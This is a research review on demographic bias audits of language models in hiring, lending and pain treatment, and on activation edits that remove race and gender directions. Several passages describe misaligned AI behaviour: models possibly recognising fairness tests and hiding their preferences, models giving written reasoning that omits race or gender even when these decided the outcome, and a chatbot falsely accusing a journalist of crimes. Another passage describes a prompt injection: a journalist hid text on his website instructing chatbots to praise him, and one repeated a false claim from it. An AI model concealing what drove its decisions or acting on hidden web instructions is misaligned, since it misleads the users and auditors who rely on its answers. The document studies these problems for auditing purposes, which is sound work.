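| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo did, but it has almost no gap because those differences favored each race about equally often. Either individual names affected its decisions in ways that cancel out between the races, or its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Gao and colleagues used settings that should make each answer repeatable, but they report no reruns of identical prompts, so their data can't separate these explanations.

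The results for gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku favouring them by as much as 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, first reversed the bias and then moved it towards neutral.

That is plausible, but the only 2023 model in the data is GPT-3.5-turbo, which called back 91 percent of applicants when the others called back between 13 and 78 percent. Gerszberg and colleagues also found that models from the same period mostly favoured women in hiring, so the older models did not all behave the same way. There is also an unexplained difference between the audits: GPT-oss-120b called back 13 percent of applicants in the race audit and 45 percent in the gender audit, although the instructions were the same.

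### How small a gap an audit can detect

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains the conflicting results. In an earlier benchmark about charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

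The researchers took twelve applications in each field and put each one under 40 different names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at once. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men. These four comparisons, across three fields and three formats, make 36 planned contrasts. About two of them should look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the contrasts was significant after this correction, and the reversal did not appear.

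Such a result means little if the audit could not have detected a gap. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and reran the analysis. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but their intervals included zero. The audit can therefore reliably detect moderate disparities, but not ones as small as those in Lukk's benchmark.

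Equivalence tests provide better evidence about small effects. An ordinary test asks whether a difference is distinguishable from zero, and a small or noisy study can fail to find one that exists. An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a difference as large as some margin chosen in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran used the largest ranking disparity in Lukk's benchmark, 0.067 positions, as their margin. In hiring, they estimated the difference between Black and White names at 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. The far end of the 90 percent interval is

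0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052

This is inside the margin, so the data rule out a disparity of 0.067 in either direction. The researchers needed 12,000 more ranking slots to get this precision, and they disclose that they collected them after seeing the first results. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a disparity the size of Lukk's there.

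They also allowed ties in the rankings. Some of Lukk's effect may come from forcing the model to rank four identical applications without ties.

### Tests that the models recognise

When the four applications differed only in the names, all five models tied them every time. These rankings can't show whether the models had a preference, because the instructions allowed equal ranks for equal applications and a tie could simply be the correct answer. When asked to say in their own words what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, so they may have recognised a test and hidden their preferences. But they gave that description equally often when the applications differed only in a detail like a hobby, and they tied all of those too.

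The researchers therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the applications also differed in quality. Across many rankings, each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. The models said without being asked that these were fairness tests only 2 percent of the time. When the researchers offered that description in a multiple-choice question, the models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised rankings. They also chose it for 74 percent of rankings with no racial contrast, so the multiple-choice figure mostly reflects the suggestion in the question.

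The order of the list also affected the rankings. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The interval for the difference between these effects includes zero, so the comparison supports the claim that order matters about as much as demographics, but not that it matters more.

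One of the study's checks, which used a reworded instruction, nearly produced a false finding because its schedule accidentally gave Black names to weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. With the reworded instruction, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but when the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

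### Pain treatment and the noise floor

Young and Matthews tested medical judgments, where human bias is well documented. Their first study gave four open models six cases of acute pain, varying the patient's race and sex across eight combinations. The prompt either stated the race and sex or gave only a name. The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases written by a clinician. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids.

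The researchers measured each model's noise floor, which is how often it changed its answer when they reran an identical prompt with a different random seed. With names as the cue, Ministral-3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 16.0 percent of these reruns. When the patient's identity changed as well as the seed, the decision changed in 18.9 percent of comparisons, so at most about three percentage points could be due to identity. In the second study, identity added a median of half a percentage point to the noise floor.

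The study also shows how one name can create an apparent bias against White men. Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but the gap came mostly from one of the two White male names used. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher on average than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. An audit with Greg Baker as its only White man would have shown a racial pattern. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may itself be noise.

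None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study remained statistically significant after a correction covering the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and in each the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered that patient opioids more often. For pain ratings, 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinician's cases ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point.

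The opioid results rule out only much larger biases. The first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the clinician's 50 cases, the smallest margin that covered every comparison was about 16 points, both for offering an opioid and for choosing the high dose. The gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study was 3.2 points. In nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases, the model offered opioids to White men in at least 95 percent of its responses, so it could hardly have offered them more often to other groups.

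A pilot showed another way a null result can be uninformative. When the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models copied it every time, and the other two usually did. A model that copies a number makes no judgment that a name could influence. The researchers removed these ratings from the main studies. Even then, Llama 3.2 gave every patient the same score in each of the six cases.

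### What a name conveys to a model

Names may have little effect because models often don't treat them as evidence of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of indicating a person's race in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement. These cues described the user asking for advice, not an applicant being assessed.

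GPT-5.2 identified Black users from an explicit statement 99.3 percent of the time, but from a first name only 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the time, depending on the list of names. For Llama-3.1-8B, the range for names was 4.7 to 11.2 percent. The race a model inferred predicted its advice better than the race the researchers meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by 1,239 dollars when users were grouped by inferred race, and by a statistically insignificant 238 dollars when they were grouped by intended race. The researchers measured these inferences by asking the models directly, which may not reveal everything the models represent about a name.

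Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue changed a model's answers compared with a prompt that had no cue. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, compared with 0.66 for users of the same race with different types of cue. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the better outcome, with intervals that did not overlap. An audit that used one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time. Names rarely caused these conflicts, because they produced almost no gap. Dialect caused many of them, but it also changes the wording of the request.

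An audit with Indian names suggests that averages can hide large differences in individual cases. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open models résumés for 14 jobs, varying whether the surname belonged to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups protected by India's constitution. They found that this had no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting. But when they removed two required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 85 to 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected group, and from 85 to 78 under Pooja Duraisamy.

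If differences like this are real, a name can affect how much a model penalises a weakness in a résumé, much as names affected how much a better résumé helped applicants in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. But the researchers searched for striking pairs after the fact, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction. Without a measure of how much these scores vary by chance, the examples suggest what to test next but are not evidence of caste bias.

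The same models gave protected-group surnames to only 7.6 to 11.3 percent of the people they invented for various jobs, although the group makes up about 29 percent of the population. So a model can associate a group with certain jobs less often and still score its members' résumés about the same on average.

### How far the audits disagree

The audits by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran produced fairly close estimates, although they seem to conflict. Both included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger audit. Vohra and Ravikiran report the gap in hiring decisions only as an average over five models, so a gap of that size in one model could largely disappear in the average. Their models also rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference in the same direction but not significant after correction. When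 Young and Matthews stated patients' race explicitly, Black patients got slightly higher pain ratings than White patients in 15 of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases. The newer models may slightly favour Black people, but only a very large audit can distinguish the effect from zero.

Changing the prompt can produce much larger effects. Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the candidates' qualifications the same and changed the language of the job posting. Six small open models recommended jobs less strongly to non-White candidates when the posting used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The models also scored women lower than men when the posting used competitive language, and cooperative language partly reversed this. The researchers stated each candidate's race or gender outright, and the competitive postings also had different job titles. Still, Gao and colleagues could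 not have found such an effect, because they gave their models only the firm, job title, location and date. Other experiments with more realistic hiring prompts have also found gaps that did not appear with simpler prompts.

Even the effect of the order in which applicants are listed varies between studies. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested favoured the first applicant in a list, while those Roy and colleagues tested favoured later ones. Two of the models in Roy and colleagues' study picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. An audit that always lists the White applicant first could therefore find a bias for or against White applicants, depending on the model.

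### Why an audit cannot locate a judgment

Suppose a model rejects Lakisha and accepts Emily with the same résumé. The two prompts differ only in the name, so the difference in the model's computation must begin there. But the gap in decisions doesn't show that the model attaches a negative judgment to the name itself. The activation at "Lakisha" might only identify the name, and the model could form the judgment at the last token, when it combines the name with the job requirements. The model could also be responding to the name's rarity or to an association with age or social class.

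A model may store judgments about names even when an audit finds no difference between them. Gao and colleagues recorded only the model's most likely answer, so if a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 95 to 70 percent, the recorded answer is still "yes". The judgment might also be present but unused, like the information that probes recover in models that give wrong answers. Later training could have taught the model to ignore it in hiring decisions but not when writing a story. And if a model judges some Black names favourably and others unfavourably, the average for the group could be zero even though the model attaches a judgment to every name.

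Name audits are well suited to a test inside the model because their prompts come in matched pairs. A researcher could take the activation at the name in one prompt, copy only the part along a good/bad direction into the other prompt, and check whether the decision changes. We would learn little from copying the whole activation in the early layers, since that amounts to changing the name. If the partial copy changes the decision, and copying the same amount along other directions does not, the model is using an evaluation stored at the name. This would be evidence of a learned attitude, not of an in-context evaluation.

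### Fairness and the Workday case

Where a model stores a judgment makes no difference to an applicant, so audits of decisions are the right tool for detecting unequal treatment. But they cover only the configuration tested. Young and Matthews found that White men received the high opioid dose in 6 percent of one model's responses and 93 percent of another's. Two versions of Gemma 3, served with different software and numerical precision, differed by about 24 percentage points on this decision. A hospital that changes its provider could therefore change treatment by far more than any racial difference in the study, even if both systems pass a name audit.

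Legal thresholds can also miss gaps that audits detect. Under the four-fifths rule, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, US regulators treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the majority group's as initial evidence of discrimination. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the callback rate for Black names was about 67 percent of the rate for White names. For GPT-3.5-turbo it was about 98 percent, which would pass easily. Yet across a million applications from people with Black names, a gap of 2.12 percentage points would mean about 21,000 fewer callbacks. Gao and colleagues point out that the later bias in favor of Black names and women is unequal treatment too.

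The best-known legal test of automated hiring is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

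The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Workday opposed a class action that could include millions of people and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 who allege age discrimination. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people alleging age discrimination. It also says that two companies built the three tools using different data, and that each customer chooses which tools to use and how to configure them.

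If that is accurate, no single name audit could settle the case. An audit of one tool would not cover the other tools or every customer's settings, and changing the name on a résumé would not test for age discrimination based on graduation dates or length of experience. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court will hear the request to break up the age group on 9 March 2027.

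## Removing race and gender from a hiring model's activations

Name audits measure a model's decisions but not what it represents about the applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied both in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found hiring prompts that led models to favour Black and female applicants, then removed information about race and gender from the models' activations and measured how much of that preference remained.

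### Simple prompts and realistic ones

In the simple prompt, the model acted as a screening agent and answered "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview an applicant. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from information technology and made four versions of each, with names and pronouns for a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest warned against racial favouritism in either direction. The four open models' racial gaps, averaged over these instructions, were at most about two percentage points.

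The realistic prompts added a company's name and a long description of its culture, copied from its careers page. Some also told the model that the job attracted more than 200 applications, that only ten people could get an interview, and that it should accept roughly the top 10 percent. With Meta's description alone, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from about 2 points to 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points. These are also averages, and under one of the four instructions Mistral's gap was almost 15 points.

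Whenever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Gaps of similar size remained when the researchers deleted the parts of Meta's page about diversity, which could have prompted the bias, and when they used a job at Palantir in Texas instead.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the gaps only in some prompts. With Meta's description, it cut Gemini's racial gap from 8.4 points to almost nothing, but adding the top-10-percent rule brought the gap back to about 7. The paper describes the gaps with reasoning alone as too small to measure, although GPT-4o's gap still averaged nearly 4 points.

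Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found gaps in the same direction using profiles that explicitly stated race and gender. Across 177 occupations, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than otherwise identical White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often. In ten pairs of models compared before and after that training, the training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold. This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that later training shapes these biases, but in these pairs it enlarged a small existing advantage instead of reversing a disadvantage.

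### Shifting activations to the midpoint

To edit a model's activations, Karvonen and Marks needed one direction for race and another for gender. They derived these directions from a separate set of short, computer-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. For race, they ran the model on versions about White people and versions about Black people. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in each group to get two means, r₊ and r₋.

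They then subtracted one mean from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, σ, so that numbers that vary a lot from token to token count for less. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction:

u = (r₊ − r₋) / σ, scaled to length 1

The edit moves every activation to the same reading along this direction, halfway between the average readings of the two groups:

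b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

If v is an activation that the model computes while reading a résumé, the edited activation is

v' = v − (v·u − b)u

The researchers made this change for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the group means are r₊ = (6, 6) and r₋ = (0, 2), and the standard deviations of the two numbers are 2 and 1. The difference between the means is (6, 4). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average readings along u are 8.4 and 1.6, and their midpoint is b = 5.

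The activation v = (6, 8) has a reading of 3.6 + 6.4 = 10, which is 5 too high. Subtracting 5u, or (3, 4), leaves (3, 4), which has a reading of 5. Another activation, (4, −3), has a reading of 0, so the edit adds (3, 4) to get (7, 1), which also has a reading of 5. The two edited activations still differ, but not along the race direction.

Ablation would have set both readings to 0. In this example, 0 is below the average for either group, so the edited activations would be unlike those of any typical applicant. That may be why the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers after ablation in the researchers' early tests, but could after the midpoint edit.

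### The gaps after the edit

The edit reduced the gaps, averaged over the four instructions, to under 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually to under 1. The table shows the results with Meta's description. A positive gap favours Black applicants, and the last column is the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | MMLU change |
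|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

Gaps under individual instructions can exceed the 2.5-point limit because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. The edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. Each instruction had 222 decisions per group, so one changed answer moves a rate by 0.45 points, and some of the remaining gaps reflect different answers on only a few résumés.

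The interview rates are a more serious complication. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias, which fits the results for Mistral, where the rate for Black applicants fell from about 46 to 33 percent and the rate for White applicants barely moved. In Gemma-3 12B, however, the edit raised the rates from 48 percent for White applicants and 59 percent for Black applicants to about 67 percent for both. Removing a racial preference doesn't explain why both rates rose above the favoured group's original rate. The edit must have changed something else that affects interview rates, and this model also had the largest loss on MMLU.

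The paper reports no comparison with edits along random directions, which would show how much of these results comes from disturbing every layer. General disturbance is unlikely to explain why the gaps narrowed, since this happened in all four models and with more than one company. It could well explain part of the change in interview rates.

Similar edits have had mixed results elsewhere. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two smaller models, one of which favoured White and Asian applicants. In Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, they selected 500 directions that represented race. Replacing each applicant's values along those directions with the average across races reduced the bias by 37 to 57 percent, but the method could fail when they changed the prompt's format. Karvonen and Marks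 took their directions from computer-written scenarios and tested them on real résumés, partly to see whether their own method had this weakness.

In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of models that make recommendations, removing gender directions from the five most gender-sensitive layers of two Qwen models reduced a measure of internal bias by a factor of three to eight but increased bias in the recommendations. *DSO* (2025), which learns a sparse set of adjustments for models that process images, found that stronger steering reduced bias further but also lowered performance more. A smaller difference between groups in the activations therefore does not guarantee fairer decisions, and researchers have to measure both.

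### Inferring race from a college

Removing the name from a résumé may not hide an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing, with one from each group in Washington and one in Atlanta.

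With Meta's description, all four models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The average gap was 7.6 points in both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, and 2.3 to 2.6 points in the other two. The edit reduced the gap to about 1 point or less in three models. In Gemma-3 12B, it reversed the gap, favouring applicants from the predominantly White colleges by 2.1 points, and by 4.5 points under one instruction.

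A college also conveys prestige and academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. Karvonen and Marks consider the edit their best evidence that they did, since the race direction came from texts unrelated to these colleges. This argument is good for Mistral, where the edit barely affected applicants' chances in simple prompts and barely lowered the model's MMLU score, but weaker for Gemma-3 12B, where the edit had wider effects.

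Later studies have used subtler cues. *Beyond the Name* (2026) created 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés. The versions of each résumé differed only in a section of additional information, which hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, sometimes more openly than others. Every version listed English as the applicant's only language, because earlier work had identified languages as the main clue to ethnicity in anonymised résumés. Each type of hint had two independently written wordings, which helps separate the effect of the background from that of a particular phrase. The college test lacked this safeguard because all its résumés used the same sentence. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which also used anonymised résumés, found that many models showed stronger systematic differences between groups when they scored résumés than when they chose between them.

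### Reasons that leave out race

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, in prompts where the decisions were clearly biased. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any in the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4o. These models had been asked for only a sentence or two, which leaves little room for a full account. But Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much more, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender either, even for the 63 résumés where changing the applicant's race or gender reversed the decision.

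One of these résumés described an electrical engineer with about twenty years of military and government experience. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that "the core IT skills are transferable". It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a "lack of modern tech company experience". Both times, it listed the military background and the untidy format as concerns, but treated them as decisive only for Todd.

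In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same set of résumés and found hidden preferences for women in five and for Black applicants in five. The effects were smaller, roughly 3 to 5 points, which fits the earlier finding that written reasoning can reduce the bias. They counted a preference as hidden if the model cited race or gender in no more than 30 percent of the cases where changing it reversed the decision.

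The models also differed in how openly they discussed race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's likely background and dismissed it as irrelevant. Such a remark doesn't show whether race affected the decision.

### Group membership or approval

The edit shows that the models used information about race and gender when they decided whom to interview, but not that they attached a good or bad evaluation to anyone. Karvonen and Marks built the race direction by comparing texts about Black and White people, not about good and bad applicants. As in a name audit, the model might form a judgment only when it combines information about race or gender with the rest of the prompt.

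The difference between the prompts somewhat supports this possibility, since the same names produced almost no gap in the simple prompt. But Mistral accepted about 87 percent of applicants there, and at such a high rate the same preference produces a smaller gap. With Meta's description, it accepted about 34 percent of White applicants and 46 percent of Black applicants, so the odds of an interview were 1.63 times as high for Black applicants. The same odds ratio in the simple prompt would have raised the acceptance rate from 86 percent to about 91 percent, a gap of 5 points. The actual gap was 2 points, so high acceptance rates explain some of the difference between the prompts, but probably not all of it.

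Experiments on mortgages also suggest that the effect of racial information depends on the decision. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. The model approved almost exactly the same share of applications with Black names as with White names. Tripathy and Buckmann then took 32 approved applications with White names and steered the activations towards the average for Black names. At the highest strength, 40 times the average difference between the groups, steering in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering applications with Black names towards the average for White names had much less effect.

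The same model favoured Black applicants by 10.3 points in hiring. A fixed evaluation attached to Black names should have pushed both decisions the same way. However, steering at 40 times the natural difference may take the model far outside its normal range. Directions based on pairs of names from the same racial group had much weaker effects, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same factor produced a smaller disturbance.

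*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) came closer to measuring an evaluation. Fuentes and Mueller built a direction from statements by experts and novices, such as people who had studied a subject for years and people just starting to learn it, and used it to steer Gemma-2 2B in a version of the same hiring task. The model accepted 49.6 percent of applicants without steering, 74.6 percent when steered towards expertise, and 24.8 percent when steered away from it.

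Readings along the directions that affected hiring also differed between demographic groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. A model can therefore represent some groups as more competent without hiring them more often. But in Llama-3 8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise readings than accepted ones, so the expertise direction may not measure the qualities that lead that model to accept an applicant. Fuentes and Mueller also took their readings at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already combined the name with the résumé and the question, so their results don't show whether the model's representation of the name itself included an evaluation.

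### What a name-only edit would add

Karvonen and Marks edited every token, so we can't tell from their results where in the text the models stored information about race. The college test included no applicant names, so the models couldn't have stored it there. To locate it in ordinary résumés, a researcher could apply the same edit only to the tokens of the applicant's name, leaving the rest unchanged, including the pronouns and email address.

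As with patching, an edit in the first layers would be much like changing the name, so an edit that starts halfway through the model would be more informative. If that edit closed the gap, information must still have been passing from the name to later tokens at that depth; otherwise, the information had probably already moved elsewhere. Nguyen and Tan found race strongly represented at the final token of the prompt, and their edits worked best at layers 10 and 12 of the 18 in Gemma 2B, so editing the activations at the name alone might come too late.

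Removal might also work better for gender than for race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), OLMo-7B wrote short descriptions of patients with a given disease. Patching a scaled-up "male" activation into one layer at the last token of the disease's name could make every patient male. Race was spread over more tokens and layers, and patching a single layer changed it less reliably.

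A successful name-only edit would show only that the model gets the applicant's race from the name. To test for an evaluation, a researcher would have to repeat the edit along an evaluative direction, built from descriptions of capable and incapable people of the same race and gender. If that edit closed the gap while a probe could still detect the applicant's race at the name, the model would be using a judgment of competence represented at the name. Because the name is at the top of the résumé, that judgment would have to come from training or from the company description and instructions earlier in the prompt.

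## Attitudes to named people and groups learned in training

Unlike most names in hiring audits, a public figure's name refers to a particular person, and a model's training data may include thousands of articles about that person, some of them hostile.

### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, wrote an article about a strange conversation with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Chatbots from several companies later described him unfavourably. When he asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him, it answered that it hated him. In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (New York Times, 2024), Roose suggested that the models had trained on coverage of the conversation and learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot.

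Roose then tried to repair his reputation. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, he added white text to his website, invisible to human visitors, with instructions for AI models to portray him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless he asked for it. Roose acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. But the hidden text also included a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, and ChatGPT repeated it, while noting that it was a joke.

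Companies are unlikely to have retrained their models within days of a change to one website, so the praise probably came from pages that the chatbots looked up while answering. That would make it an in-context evaluation. The earlier hostility could have come from training, as Roose thought, or from the old articles, if the chatbots looked those up too. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would have helped to show which. Roose also had no comparison, such as a journalist with as much press coverage but no history with a chatbot. A chatbot may also give a dramatic answer simply because it was asked how it feels about someone.

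The Decoder mentions a second journalist, Martin Bernklau, whose case is closer to Dana's. Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused him of crimes he had covered for years as a court reporter. It seems to have attached other people's deeds to the person who described them. Unlike people who show spontaneous trait transference, Copilot also got wrong who did what. Bernklau's name presumably appears next to these crimes in many articles, so this looks more like a binding error than a judgment of his character.

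### How a model recognises a name

An attitude to Roose can affect an answer only if the model links the name to the right person. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentions of the same entity have similar activations in five models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3. Identifying the entity is difficult when several entities share a name, as with Barack and Michelle Obama, or when one entity has several names.

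The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each mention. Because a transformer's activation at a token reflects only the text up to that point, they gave the model every sentence twice and used the second copy, where the activation could reflect the whole sentence. They then measured how well the activations formed one cluster per entity, with a score of 1 meaning perfect separation. For Joe Biden, for example, the score combines the share of mentions in his cluster that refer to him with the share of all mentions of him that fall in that cluster.

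The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8. Over the same layers, the activations for Georgia the country separated from those for Georgia the US state. The model scored only 0.5 when an entity's names looked very different, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. A judgment learned under one name might therefore not appear under another.

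The researchers computed these scores after compressing each activation to 20 numbers, using directions chosen to best separate the entities. The scores show that an entity's identity can be recovered from the activations, though identity may be a small part of each activation.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name a model stores at the name's last token. For example, they took the activation at "tower" in "Eiffel tower" and gave it to the model without the surrounding text, along with a vector trained to make the model write out the full name. The best models reproduced the exact name up to 65 percent of the time. Phi-2, one of these models, reproduced 9 percent of random three-token sequences, so the models seem to treat names specially. When it could copy from the original text,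 Phi-2 reached 93 percent.

The models therefore often leave part of a name in the earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length. A probe for learned attitudes at a surname token such as "Roose" should be more likely to work for famous people than for obscure ones, whose surname token may not identify them.

### A cook named Mary Mallon

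In a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a famous name, Mary Mallon, changed how the model weighed evidence. Mallon, or "Typhoid Mary", was a cook who spread typhoid without having symptoms. Each prompt described the suspected source of an outbreak, and the model had to judge whether the information justified public health action. The prompts varied in the suspect's name, occupation, symptoms and test result, and in the disease.

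The model was more likely to answer yes for Mary Mallon than for 33 common names or for similar names such as Mary Mallan. The name's effect was largest when the test was positive and smallest when it was negative. In typhoid scenarios, even after a negative test, the model also listed isolating the cook as its first measure for Mallon, but not for either of the comparison names.

"Mallon" and "Mallan" differ only in their last token, so the effect is easy to trace. In layers 0 to 5, patching that token with its counterpart from the "Mallan" prompt removed the whole effect. At layer 6 it removed 71 percent, because some of the information had already moved to the bracket after the name. In the second half of the model, most of the effect was no longer at the name. By layer 17, patching the token where the model makes its decision removed over 90 percent.

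It is less clear that the model has an attitude to Mallon. She did carry typhoid, which is relevant in an outbreak, though a modern namesake would deserve a fairer hearing. If the model regarded her as dangerous or untrustworthy in general, her name should also count against her in other situations. In a preliminary test about an accountant suspected of a data breach, the name still shifted some answers, but by much less. These results cover only one name, and the detailed ones come from one model.

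### Measuring attitudes in text and in predictions

*VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) measures language models' attitudes to 2,613 people, countries, religions, historical events and other subjects. Six models, including Gemma 4, YandexGPT 5 Lite and Qwen 3.6, each wrote a short evaluation of every subject, for a total of 15,678 texts. Another model then scored each text from 0 to 1 on valence (how positive it is towards the subject), arousal (how tense or intense it is) and dominance (how powerful the subject appears).

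The valence scores correlated with human ratings at 0.94 on 325 subjects. The arousal and dominance scores are less reliable, partly because people also disagree about them. Chetvergov and colleagues report that 41 percent of texts with neutral valence had marked arousal or dominance, but that share fell below 1 percent when they required two scoring models to agree.

The scores also depend on whether the scorer rates the text's treatment of the named subject or the text as a whole. A text about a massacre, for example, can be grim throughout without criticising the victims. When the scorer rated the whole text, the three scores together moved by an average distance of 0.24, with the largest change in dominance.

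Even valence towards the subject doesn't reliably indicate approval. Texts about the Rohingya, a persecuted people from Myanmar, scored 0.93 for favourability but 0 for valence, about the same valence as texts about the Khmer Rouge, the regime responsible for mass killings in Cambodia. The valence score seems to reflect the suffering of the Rohingya and condemnation of the Khmer Rouge, so, as with characters' emotions, it is easy to confuse bad things happening to people with the people being bad.

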